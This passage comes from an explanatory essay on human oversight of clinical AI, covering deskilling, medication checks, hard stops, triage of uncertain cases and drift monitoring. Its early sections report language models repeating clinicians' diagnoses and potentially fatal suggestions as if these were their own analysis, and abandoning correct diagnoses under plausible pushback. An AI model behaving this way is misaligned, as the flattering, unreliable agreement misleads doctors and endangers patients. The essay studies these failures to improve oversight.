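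But nobody seems to have published the breakdown that Amoei and colleagues want from a hospital's own cases, which would take a lot of work. Their proposed test rejects a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence would produce. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

A model and a clinician who make different mistakes when they work separately can start to make the same ones once the model sees the clinician's opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all of them in only 3%.

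*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly with 61 published cases and eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each model first analysed the case alone, then got the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o, an older model, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed.

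The models also repeated some of the clinician's proposed next steps that expert reviewers thought could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A doctor would find this hard to notice because the model presents the repeated suggestion as part of its own analysis. This is a shared-cause failure, in which the doctor seems to have a second opinion but both opinions depend on the same first guess.

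Good reasoning from the clinician had a larger effect, making the models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis. Some of that gain was probably copying, because the clinician's list already contained the diagnosis. Hiding the doctor's opinion from the model could remove some useful information along with the harmful influence.

Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models about their diagnoses. When GPT-4o was wrong and was given an argument for the correct diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and was given a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, it switched 97% of the time. A doctor who has argued for a diagnosis therefore learns almost nothing from GPT-4o's agreement. A model that ignores the doctor isn't ideal either. GPT-5's reasoning versions abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction only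 about 27% of the time.

### Do doctors lose skills that they stop using?

A reviewer needs enough skill to know what the right answer looks like. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who only watches automation may become an inexperienced one. She also thought the automated plants of her time were relying on skills that operators had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

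The best-known medical evidence comes from the study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics, which introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. Doctors then performed colonoscopies with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. They found one in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

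The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the clinics' caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

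The results with AI give another reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than they had done without it before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials also got worse at working without it. The patients or working conditions in the second period may also have made adenomas less likely to turn up, with or without AI. The study can't separate these explanations. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

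van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination. They think this is unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a demanding condition, because a reviewer can't tell in advance when the AI will be wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team said it had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

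A later study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no lasting drop in how often the doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
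| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before.

Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have got used to its help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would make permanent loss of skill less of a worry, but hospitals generally introduce AI to keep using it, so the Polish study is closer to what would happen if the software failed for a day.

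The Norwegian data are also compatible with a real decline among the experienced doctors, from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland. The study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

Other evidence on skill loss is mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill caused by the AI.

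Trainees are closer to Bainbridge's later generations, because some now learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

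## Which checks catch more errors than a reviewer's signature?

A hospital that can't rely on its reviewers to stay attentive can add checks that depend less on their attention. Some are old and simple, such as software that rejects impossible numbers. Others change how a machine presents its advice, or measure how many errors get through.

Two wrong temperatures help to compare the checks. A nurse who swaps two digits can record 37 °C as 73 °C, a temperature no living patient has. A patient with a temperature of 38.2 °C can be charted at 37.4 °C because the thermometer reads low or someone mistypes the number. That reading looks ordinary and hides a fever.

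### Limits on implausible values

The simplest check compares a number with a range. A record that accepts only temperatures between 25 and 45 °C rejects 73 °C but accepts 37.4 °C, even if that reading is wrong. A range narrow enough to exclude 37.4 °C would flag a large share of patients, because so many have a temperature close to that. Comparing each reading with the patient's previous one works a little better. A drop from 38.3 °C to 37.4 °C within an hour could prompt the nurse to measure again, but paracetamol can cause the same drop, and the first reading of a visit has no earlier one to compare it with.

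Infusion pumps apply the same idea to doses. The hospital loads each drug's usual doses into the pump, and a nurse can override a "soft" limit but not a "hard" one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of ways to prevent medication errors, describes a study of 124,229 programmed infusions in which the pumps prevented 36,942 departures from the limits. That is about three for every ten infusions, so it seems unlikely that all of them were dangerous. Some were probably repeated attempts at the same infusion, or reasonable doses that fell outside a narrow limit.

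Dose limits are good at stopping tenfold and thousandfold errors but worse at stopping doubled doses. They can also have a shared-cause failure, in which the same mistake makes both the dose and the limit wrong. Suppose the maximum is 15 mg per kilogram and someone enters a child's weight of 44 lb as 44 kg. The child weighs 20 kg and should get no more than 300 mg, but the software calculates a maximum of 660 mg and accepts a dose of 600 mg. A fixed maximum for the child's age would not depend on the entered weight.

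### Barcode scanning

Barcode scanning warns the nurse if the patient or the drug doesn't match the order. This protects the last step, giving the drug, where staff in Boston intercepted only 2% of errors in 1993.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared error rates in an American teaching hospital before and after its units adopted barcode scanning. Digital Health reports that the researchers observed more than 14,000 doses. Excluding timing errors, they found error rates of 11.5% without scanning and 6.8% with it. If nothing else relevant changed at the same time, scanning prevented about one error for every 21 doses.

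Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, summarise four reviews with similar findings. Scanning barcodes seems to reduce wrong doses, wrong drugs and wrong patients but has little effect on timing, and its benefit varies a lot between studies. One reason may be that nurses often depart from the intended procedure. Nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of the 5,793 doses in a study cited by the review of nursing interventions. The equipment also doesn't always suit the ward. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that medicines patients bring from home may carry different barcodes from the hospital's own stock.

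Scanning a wristband can help put a temperature into the right patient's record, but it can't show that the temperature is wrong, just as the scanner in San Francisco couldn't show that 38½ tablets were too many.

### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should get without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose and asking for agreement.

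*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) shows how rarely nurses at one children's hospital did independent double checks. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check under hospital rules. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of those 3,563 doses and an independent check for 36 (1.0%). Among the same doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

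When the rules let nurses decide, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may ask for help when something bothers them, so the second nurse has a specific question to answer. It is also possible that the more careful nurses asked more often and would have made fewer errors anyway.

The study is strong evidence against routine primed checks but provides little evidence about independent ones, because 36 doses are too few to judge them by.

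Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. If both sets of figures applied to the same ward, nurses would spend about 124 hours on checks to prevent one error. The true figure is probably lower, because the older study found far fewer errors than observers found in the barcode study and likely missed most of them.

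Nurses have understandable reasons for not doing the check properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse got in the way. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no point in repeating the whole procedure for an unchanged dose, reasoning, usually correctly, that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks only where the risk is high and giving nurses the time and staff to do them.

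A second nurse checking the chart would notice an impossible reading of 73 °C. To catch a plausible but wrong reading of 37.4 °C, the nurse would have to take the temperature again with a different thermometer, like the separate one GE Healthcare recommended for babies under its warmers. Even then, an unbiased thermometer with the random error in the earlier example would show a fever only about 75% of the time in a patient whose true temperature is 38.2 °C. Repeating the measurement for every patient would double the work, so it makes most sense for those who look ill but have a reading just below the cut-off.

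### Hard stops

The doctor and the pharmacist in San Francisco could each close a correct warning and carry on. A hard stop blocks the order instead.

The best-known test of software that refuses risky orders involved the antibiotic Septra, which can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Brian Strom and his colleagues began a randomised trial in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, and published the results in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. If a clinician in one group ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, the software refused the order. The clinician could override the refusal by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned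 the clinician about the risk, as under the existing hospital policy.

After 57% of the 194 hard stops, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, where the software only recorded when it would have blocked an order, the figure was 13.5% of 148 occasions. The effect weakened after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

The study's ethics board at first doubted that it was fair to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful tool. It later ended the trial early because the hard stop had interfered with treatment that four patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no resulting infections or blood clots.

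Four of the 52 patients involved in the hard stops, or about one in 13, had a needed treatment delayed or missed. The trial counted orders and did not measure bleeding. Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, and their figures are not enough to determine this.

Other attempts to change prescribing have backfired too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. But in one of them, infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner.

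Hard stops are therefore safest for orders that no patient could need, such as 38½ tablets of Septra at once. Prescribing warfarin with Septra is usually a bad idea but occasionally the right one, so software that can't distinguish these cases should let clinicians override the stop quickly.

The same reasoning applies to the two temperatures:

| Check | 73 °C | 37.4 °C for a patient at 38.2 °C |
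|---|---|---|
| Limit on plausible values, with a warning | Caught, unless the nurse closes the warning | Missed |
| The same limit as a hard stop | Caught | Missed |
| Barcode on the wristband | Missed | Missed |
| Second nurse who reads the chart | Probably caught | Missed |
| Second nurse who reads the thermometer's display | Caught | Caught only if the first nurse miscopied it |
| Second nurse with a different thermometer | Caught | Caught about three times in four |

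### Changing how the advice appears

Some software gives reasons for its advice so that reviewers can notice bad ones. The 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave little support to this idea, as did later experiments with nursing students and on skin conditions. Clinicians' trust may not come from explanations, either. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes a hospital's sepsis software that clinicians trusted because they had seen it assess patients correctly.

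An explanation usually comes from the same model as the advice, so it isn't an independent check. It can still help if it includes a fact the reader can check. For example, "Based on a weight of 44 kg" would alert a nurse who is looking at a small child, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray is much harder to check.

Another option is to change whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), in which 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 that set out where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with theirs. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

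The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This doesn't mean they would catch more of its mistakes, because the AI scored 87% by itself and the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so following it was usually a good idea. Among the doctors who answered first, the AI's opinion improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. In the heart-sounds trial, where the AI became unreliable, judging first did not help.

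A model may repeat a doctor's opinion if it is given that opinion first, so a hospital that wants two separate opinions has to make sure neither is shared until both are complete. This is easy with software, which can analyse the case before the doctor types anything.

One doctor in the trial noticed that the model had wrongly described a patient as having a fever. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual American cut-off of 100.4 °F (38.0 °C), and the model agreed as soon as the doctor objected. The doctor could catch the error because the case included the actual temperature.

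A warning about particular answers may work better than a general instruction to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families.

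Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the cues probably help, but by how much is uncertain. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may account for all of the gain or only part of it.

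The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because a person wrote them and they contradicted what a good model would normally recommend. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training may well make the same one, and the light would then be green despite the error. A test with the models' own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

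### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can let the machine handle the cases it rates as certain and send only the rest to a clinician. The Doctronic software does something like this when it passes some requests to a physician, although in phase one a physician also approves the others.

Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It sends the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to a reviewer. These include 35 of the 50 errors, and the reviewer catches 28 of those 35 (80%), so 22 errors remain. In general, if the machine makes E errors and sends a share d of them to the reviewer, who catches a share c of those, E(1 − dc) errors remain.

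A reviewer who checked all 1,000 cases and caught 80% of the errors would miss 10. But only one case in 20 would contain an error, compared with more than one in six of those the machine passes to a reviewer. If boredom and lack of time lowered the catch rate to 40%, the reviewer would miss 30 errors, more than the 22 that remain when the machine selects which cases to review. So having a reviewer check a few cases can be safer than having a tired reviewer check them all.

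The weakness is that even a perfect reviewer can't correct the 15 errors the machine made with confidence, because the reviewer never sees them. A machine's confidence usually reflects how well a case fits the patterns it has learned, not whether the information about the patient is true. If a sepsis model receives a temperature of 37.4 °C for a patient at 38.2 °C, it may predict with high confidence that the patient is well. A language model's confidence may be just as high when it adds a "fever" that nobody recorded.

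In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose a chain in which cheap models sort the cases, better models examine the doubtful ones, and people review only those that are still unresolved or especially risky. They worry that a mediocre model sending cases straight to reviewers would overwhelm them with false alarms. The chain would save reviewers' time, but the paper doesn't test whether the design would make patients safer. If a cheap model at the start confidently dismisses a case, that case won't reach the better models.

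Two additions would help. The first is to choose some cases for review by how much harm an error could do, which Zabolotnii and colleagues also recommend. A person would then check a dose of 100 units of insulin, however high the machine's confidence. The second is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases. In the example above, a sample of 100 from the 800 confident cases would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 15 errors. Most of the errors would remain uncorrected, but the hospital would learn that they exist.

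The best person to ask also depends on the case, since a case that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the reviewer. Everett and colleagues describe earlier work on breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. In that work, researchers trained a model to perform best where pathologists did worst and to learn when to defer to them.

### Software that checks software

Software can read far more than clinicians can. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations that people had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. It argues that clinicians can't review every message without getting tired and making mistakes. Occasional, unplanned review would probably miss important failures.

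The PDSQI-9 (Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument) is a nine-item checklist for judging medical summaries on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. A language model can fill it in instead of a physician, which makes it possible to score every summary a hospital produces.

Good agreement with physicians' scores is reassuring about average quality, but a checker that achieves it may still miss rare errors. If 5% of summaries contain a dangerous mistake, a checker that marks every summary safe agrees with a perfect physician 95% of the time and catches none of the mistakes. A hospital needs to know what share of the dangerous summaries the checker flags and how many safe ones it flags by mistake.

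How many errors a check catches also depends on where the checker gets its information. A model that checks its own draft may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A different model may not, but language models tend to make similar errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a flawless checker will approve a false "fever" if it appears in the note that both models read. A simple program could catch this by comparing the summary with the temperature chart, but it would fail if the chart showed 37.4 °C for a patient who had a fever.

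*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* suggests that growing agreement between automated and human evaluation is a sign that the feedback process is working. Agreement could also grow because clinicians have begun to copy the software's scores. A hospital can distinguish the two by having clinicians score a sample before they see the automated result.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

A hospital can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. This measures how often its own reviewers fail, which none of the checks above do.

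*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested participants in a simulation of giving opioids, with eight errors and hazards to find or avoid. The typical participant dealt with six of the eight, but only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, and only 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. The typical participant also completed just one of the seven steps of the double check. A hospital could use such results to decide which errors need a barcode or a hard stop. People who know they are in a simulation are probably more alert than they would be on a ward, so detection rates in practice may be lower.

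Hospitals could also plant errors in AI drafts during ordinary work, if the software reliably removed any the reviewer missed before anyone acted on them. A single failure to do so would put a false diagnosis in a real record. Using copies of old cases would be safer, though reviewers might recognise them as a test.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The planted errors also have to be as plausible as real ones, or the test will overestimate the catch rate. Finding errors more often may also make reviewers more attentive, in which case the measured rate would be too high for periods without planted errors.

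The alternative is to use the machine's real errors. Someone compares a sample of drafts with the source, marks every error, and then checks which errors remain in the signed records. The trial in the children's emergency department measured its catch rates this way. Comparing the draft only with the signed record would show what clinicians changed, but an error they missed would look the same as a correct sentence.

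Finding serious errors by checking drafts takes a lot of reading when those errors are rare. At the rate in the University of California, Davis pilot, a hospital would have to check about 750 drafts to find 40 with a potentially serious error. If each took ten minutes, a clinician would need about 125 hours.

### Watching for drift

A routine technical check revealed that an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System had become less accurate over time, a problem engineers call drift. The algorithm predicted which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would talk to them about their wishes. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* (2025) reports that it became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found this, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that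 a patient needed.

Monitoring can also catch errors that no reviewer could see in a single patient. Suppose a hospital buys thermometers that read 0.3 °C low. A reviewer can't tell that one reading of 37.4 °C is wrong, but the error is easy to detect in the average of many readings. If recorded temperatures across the hospital have a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, the average of 1,000 readings has a standard error of 0.7 / √1,000, or about 0.02 °C. The new thermometers would lower that average by more than ten times its standard error.

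A cold-weather surge in patients or a new ward could also shift the average, so someone still has to find the cause. An overall average can also hide a problem that affects only some patients, like the one with forehead scanners in Bhavani's study. To find it, the hospital would have to compare each group's readings separately with those from another type of thermometer.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software built for this kind of monitoring. A new model first runs with its results hidden from clinicians. The platform records each input and output, the model version and what the clinician did with the result, so staff can see changes in the incoming images before they know the patients' outcomes. Clinicians can also rate a result, and a bad rating opens a short list of possible reasons. The automatic records are probably more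 dependable than these ratings, because clinicians have to notice a fault to report it, and most participants in the heart-sounds trial didn't notice one.

There is little agreement on how to monitor clinical AI well. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement suggests that hospitals at least check each tool on a fixed schedule and decide in advance what result would make them reconsider using it. It adds that methods for monitoring AI that writes text are still immature.

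*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" once software goes live. Researchers may not have described existing oversight, or may have published before the hospital set any up. Even if none of the 12 hospitals had formal oversight, a sample this small is compatible with up to about 22% of similar projects having it, though most would still lack it.

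Cost is one likely reason. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable if it improved care but made it 20% more expensive. A hospital that buys software to save clinicians' time may be reluctant to have them spend time checking it.

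## Should a clinician always have the last word?

Regulators usually respond to doubts about medical AI by asking a clinician to approve its output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write in The BMJ that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend this. But across studies, reviewers have caught from about a quarter to four fifths of a machine's errors, and they also reject some correct output. Some critics therefore want hospitals to redesign the review, and others would drop it for certain tasks.

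### The case for requiring a clinician

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, insists that physicians stay involved in medical decisions made with AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency department. The AMA's August 2026 framework, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, makes physicians responsible for keeping patients' trust, weighing competing risks and deciding which tasks must stay with people.

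*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a more careful argument by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and many patients differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline. For example, a guideline may favour a blood thinner for a patient who falls often and would rather accept a higher risk of stroke than a higher risk of bleeding. Parsons and Rodman think someone has to be accountable for such a choice, and that an accountable clinician weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

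This is a good reason to involve a clinician in choices that depend on what the patient wants, but a weaker reason to have one confirm whether a photograph shows bleeding at the back of the eye, a question with a right answer. Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician's ownership of a decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", so a quick signature is not enough.

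The AMA has a professional interest in keeping doctors central, but it doesn't oppose every use of AI without them. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal that would let hospitals charge for scans, laboratory results and heart recordings interpreted by an algorithm without a physician. Nursing organisations object that hospitals could bill for an algorithm's work but still couldn't bill for a bedside nurse's work.

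The AMA is stricter with health insurers. In June 2026 it adopted a policy against using AI in place of a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to pay for care, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Arizona has required something similar since July. Before an insurer there refuses care as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually and can't rely only on someone else's recommendation, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. Knight's article comes from a company that sells software to insurers, so it has an interest in the subject. But the Arizona rule is a useful model because it concentrates the physician's time on refusals, which can leave a patient without treatment.

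### Patients who have no specialist

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring clinician review in every case would defeat one of the main purposes of medical AI. In an interview with Michigan Law, he gives the example of software that can do part of an ophthalmologist's job. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the software is of little use in a town without one.

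Price also doubts that the available clinicians are good reviewers, since many lack the time or training and tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes his alternative. Where clinicians stay in the loop, hospitals should give them a specific and limited job, such as checking a result for accuracy or explaining it kindly to a patient, because someone can do one of these well without doing the other. In the longer term, Price wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, in the kinds of places where clinicians are scarce, and experts to check random samples once it is in use.

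Testing the software without a reviewer would show how well it works on its own. If specialists correct its mistakes during a trial, the results can't show how it would perform in a clinic that has no specialists.

But software that works in one hospital can fail in another. Price himself cites a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A clinic without specialists is more likely to differ from the places where developers test their software, and less likely to notice a failure. Price acknowledges that smaller hospitals often lack the staff to test AI locally, so he wants national bodies and large medical centres to develop standards for them.

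Whether to drop the reviewer in such a clinic depends partly on what care patients would get otherwise. A system with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital full of specialists may still be an improvement for people who would wait a year for an appointment.

### Review that exists mainly on paper

Other critics would keep the clinician but say current arrangements often achieve little. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a June 2026 Lancet article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human review as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They blame time pressure, automation bias and hospitals that give clinicians little chance to question the software. They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians see very many patients, a rule that assumes a reviewer is always available is unrealistic and may increase the risk.

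Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that a reviewer may not see harm that falls mainly on one group of patients. For example, forehead thermometers seemed to miss more fevers in Black patients, but no single reading would have revealed the pattern. They therefore propose giving communities the power to suspend a harmful system. They also want clinicians to treat AI output as one contribution to a discussion, and the law to shift responsibility towards the organisations that build and use AI.

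Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar complaint in The BMJ, arguing that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They say this relies on the fragile assumption that someone can care for patients and reliably detect a complex system's errors at the same time. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a proposal to give reviewers what they need, such as time and authority, from the moment a hospital buys a system until the hospital retires it.

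Clinician review catches some errors, so "symbolic" is too strong as a general description of it. Clinicians in the children's emergency department removed most of the unsupported statements in AI drafts, but they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital can't tell how well review works just from having it, so it has to measure which errors its own clinicians catch and which they miss.

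### When do people and AI do better together?

Requiring a clinician to review a machine's decisions makes most sense if the two together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, most of them done before today's language models existed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

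Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the machine, while those who are worse at it tend to overrule the machine at the wrong moments.

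*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is an August 2026 essay in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. After reviewing studies published since January 2024, they argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such tasks alone in some, perhaps many, settings by 2030, and they think keeping a doctor in the loop will then tend to make care worse. Two of the four have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla founded an investment firm.

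Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. That is likely if all errors are equally serious. Out of 10,000 outputs, such an AI would get 10 wrong, and a reviewer who caught 8 of them would do more harm than good by spoiling more than 8 correct ones. But if each error caught would have done 100 times as much harm as each one introduced, the reviewer could spoil up to 800 before doing more harm than good. The conclusion depends on which errors the reviewer catches, and few AI systems have shown 99.9% accuracy with real patients.

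Recent studies of language models do show doctors making too little use of good advice, as the physicians who used GPT-5.4 in Wu and colleagues' study did. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. It adds that many participants had never used an advanced model, so some of the gap may close with practice.

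Most of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already collected the important facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes from a table of such studies that AI's clinical reasoning is improving rapidly, but that the studies don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Robert Wachter, who investigated the overdose in San Francisco, raises a related objection, citing an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when lay people described a case to it than when it received a written summary.

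In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say the Oxford participants were describing someone else's illness, so they could tell the AI about a "bad headache" when the patient had the "worst headache" of their life. They also cite a test in which experts rated how well Google's medical model AMIE and doctors drew out the complaints of actors playing patients. The ratings were favourable in 97% of cases for AMIE and 50% for the doctors. But the doctors had to type their questions in a chat window, which isn't how most of them normally work.

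Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best example with real patients is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 online urgent care visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient and decided what to do. Expert physicians later rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler count this as a case where physicians with AI did worse than AI alone, because the physicians had access to the AI's advice. However, the researchers didn't know whether the physicians had read it, and the experts knew which recommendations came from the AI.

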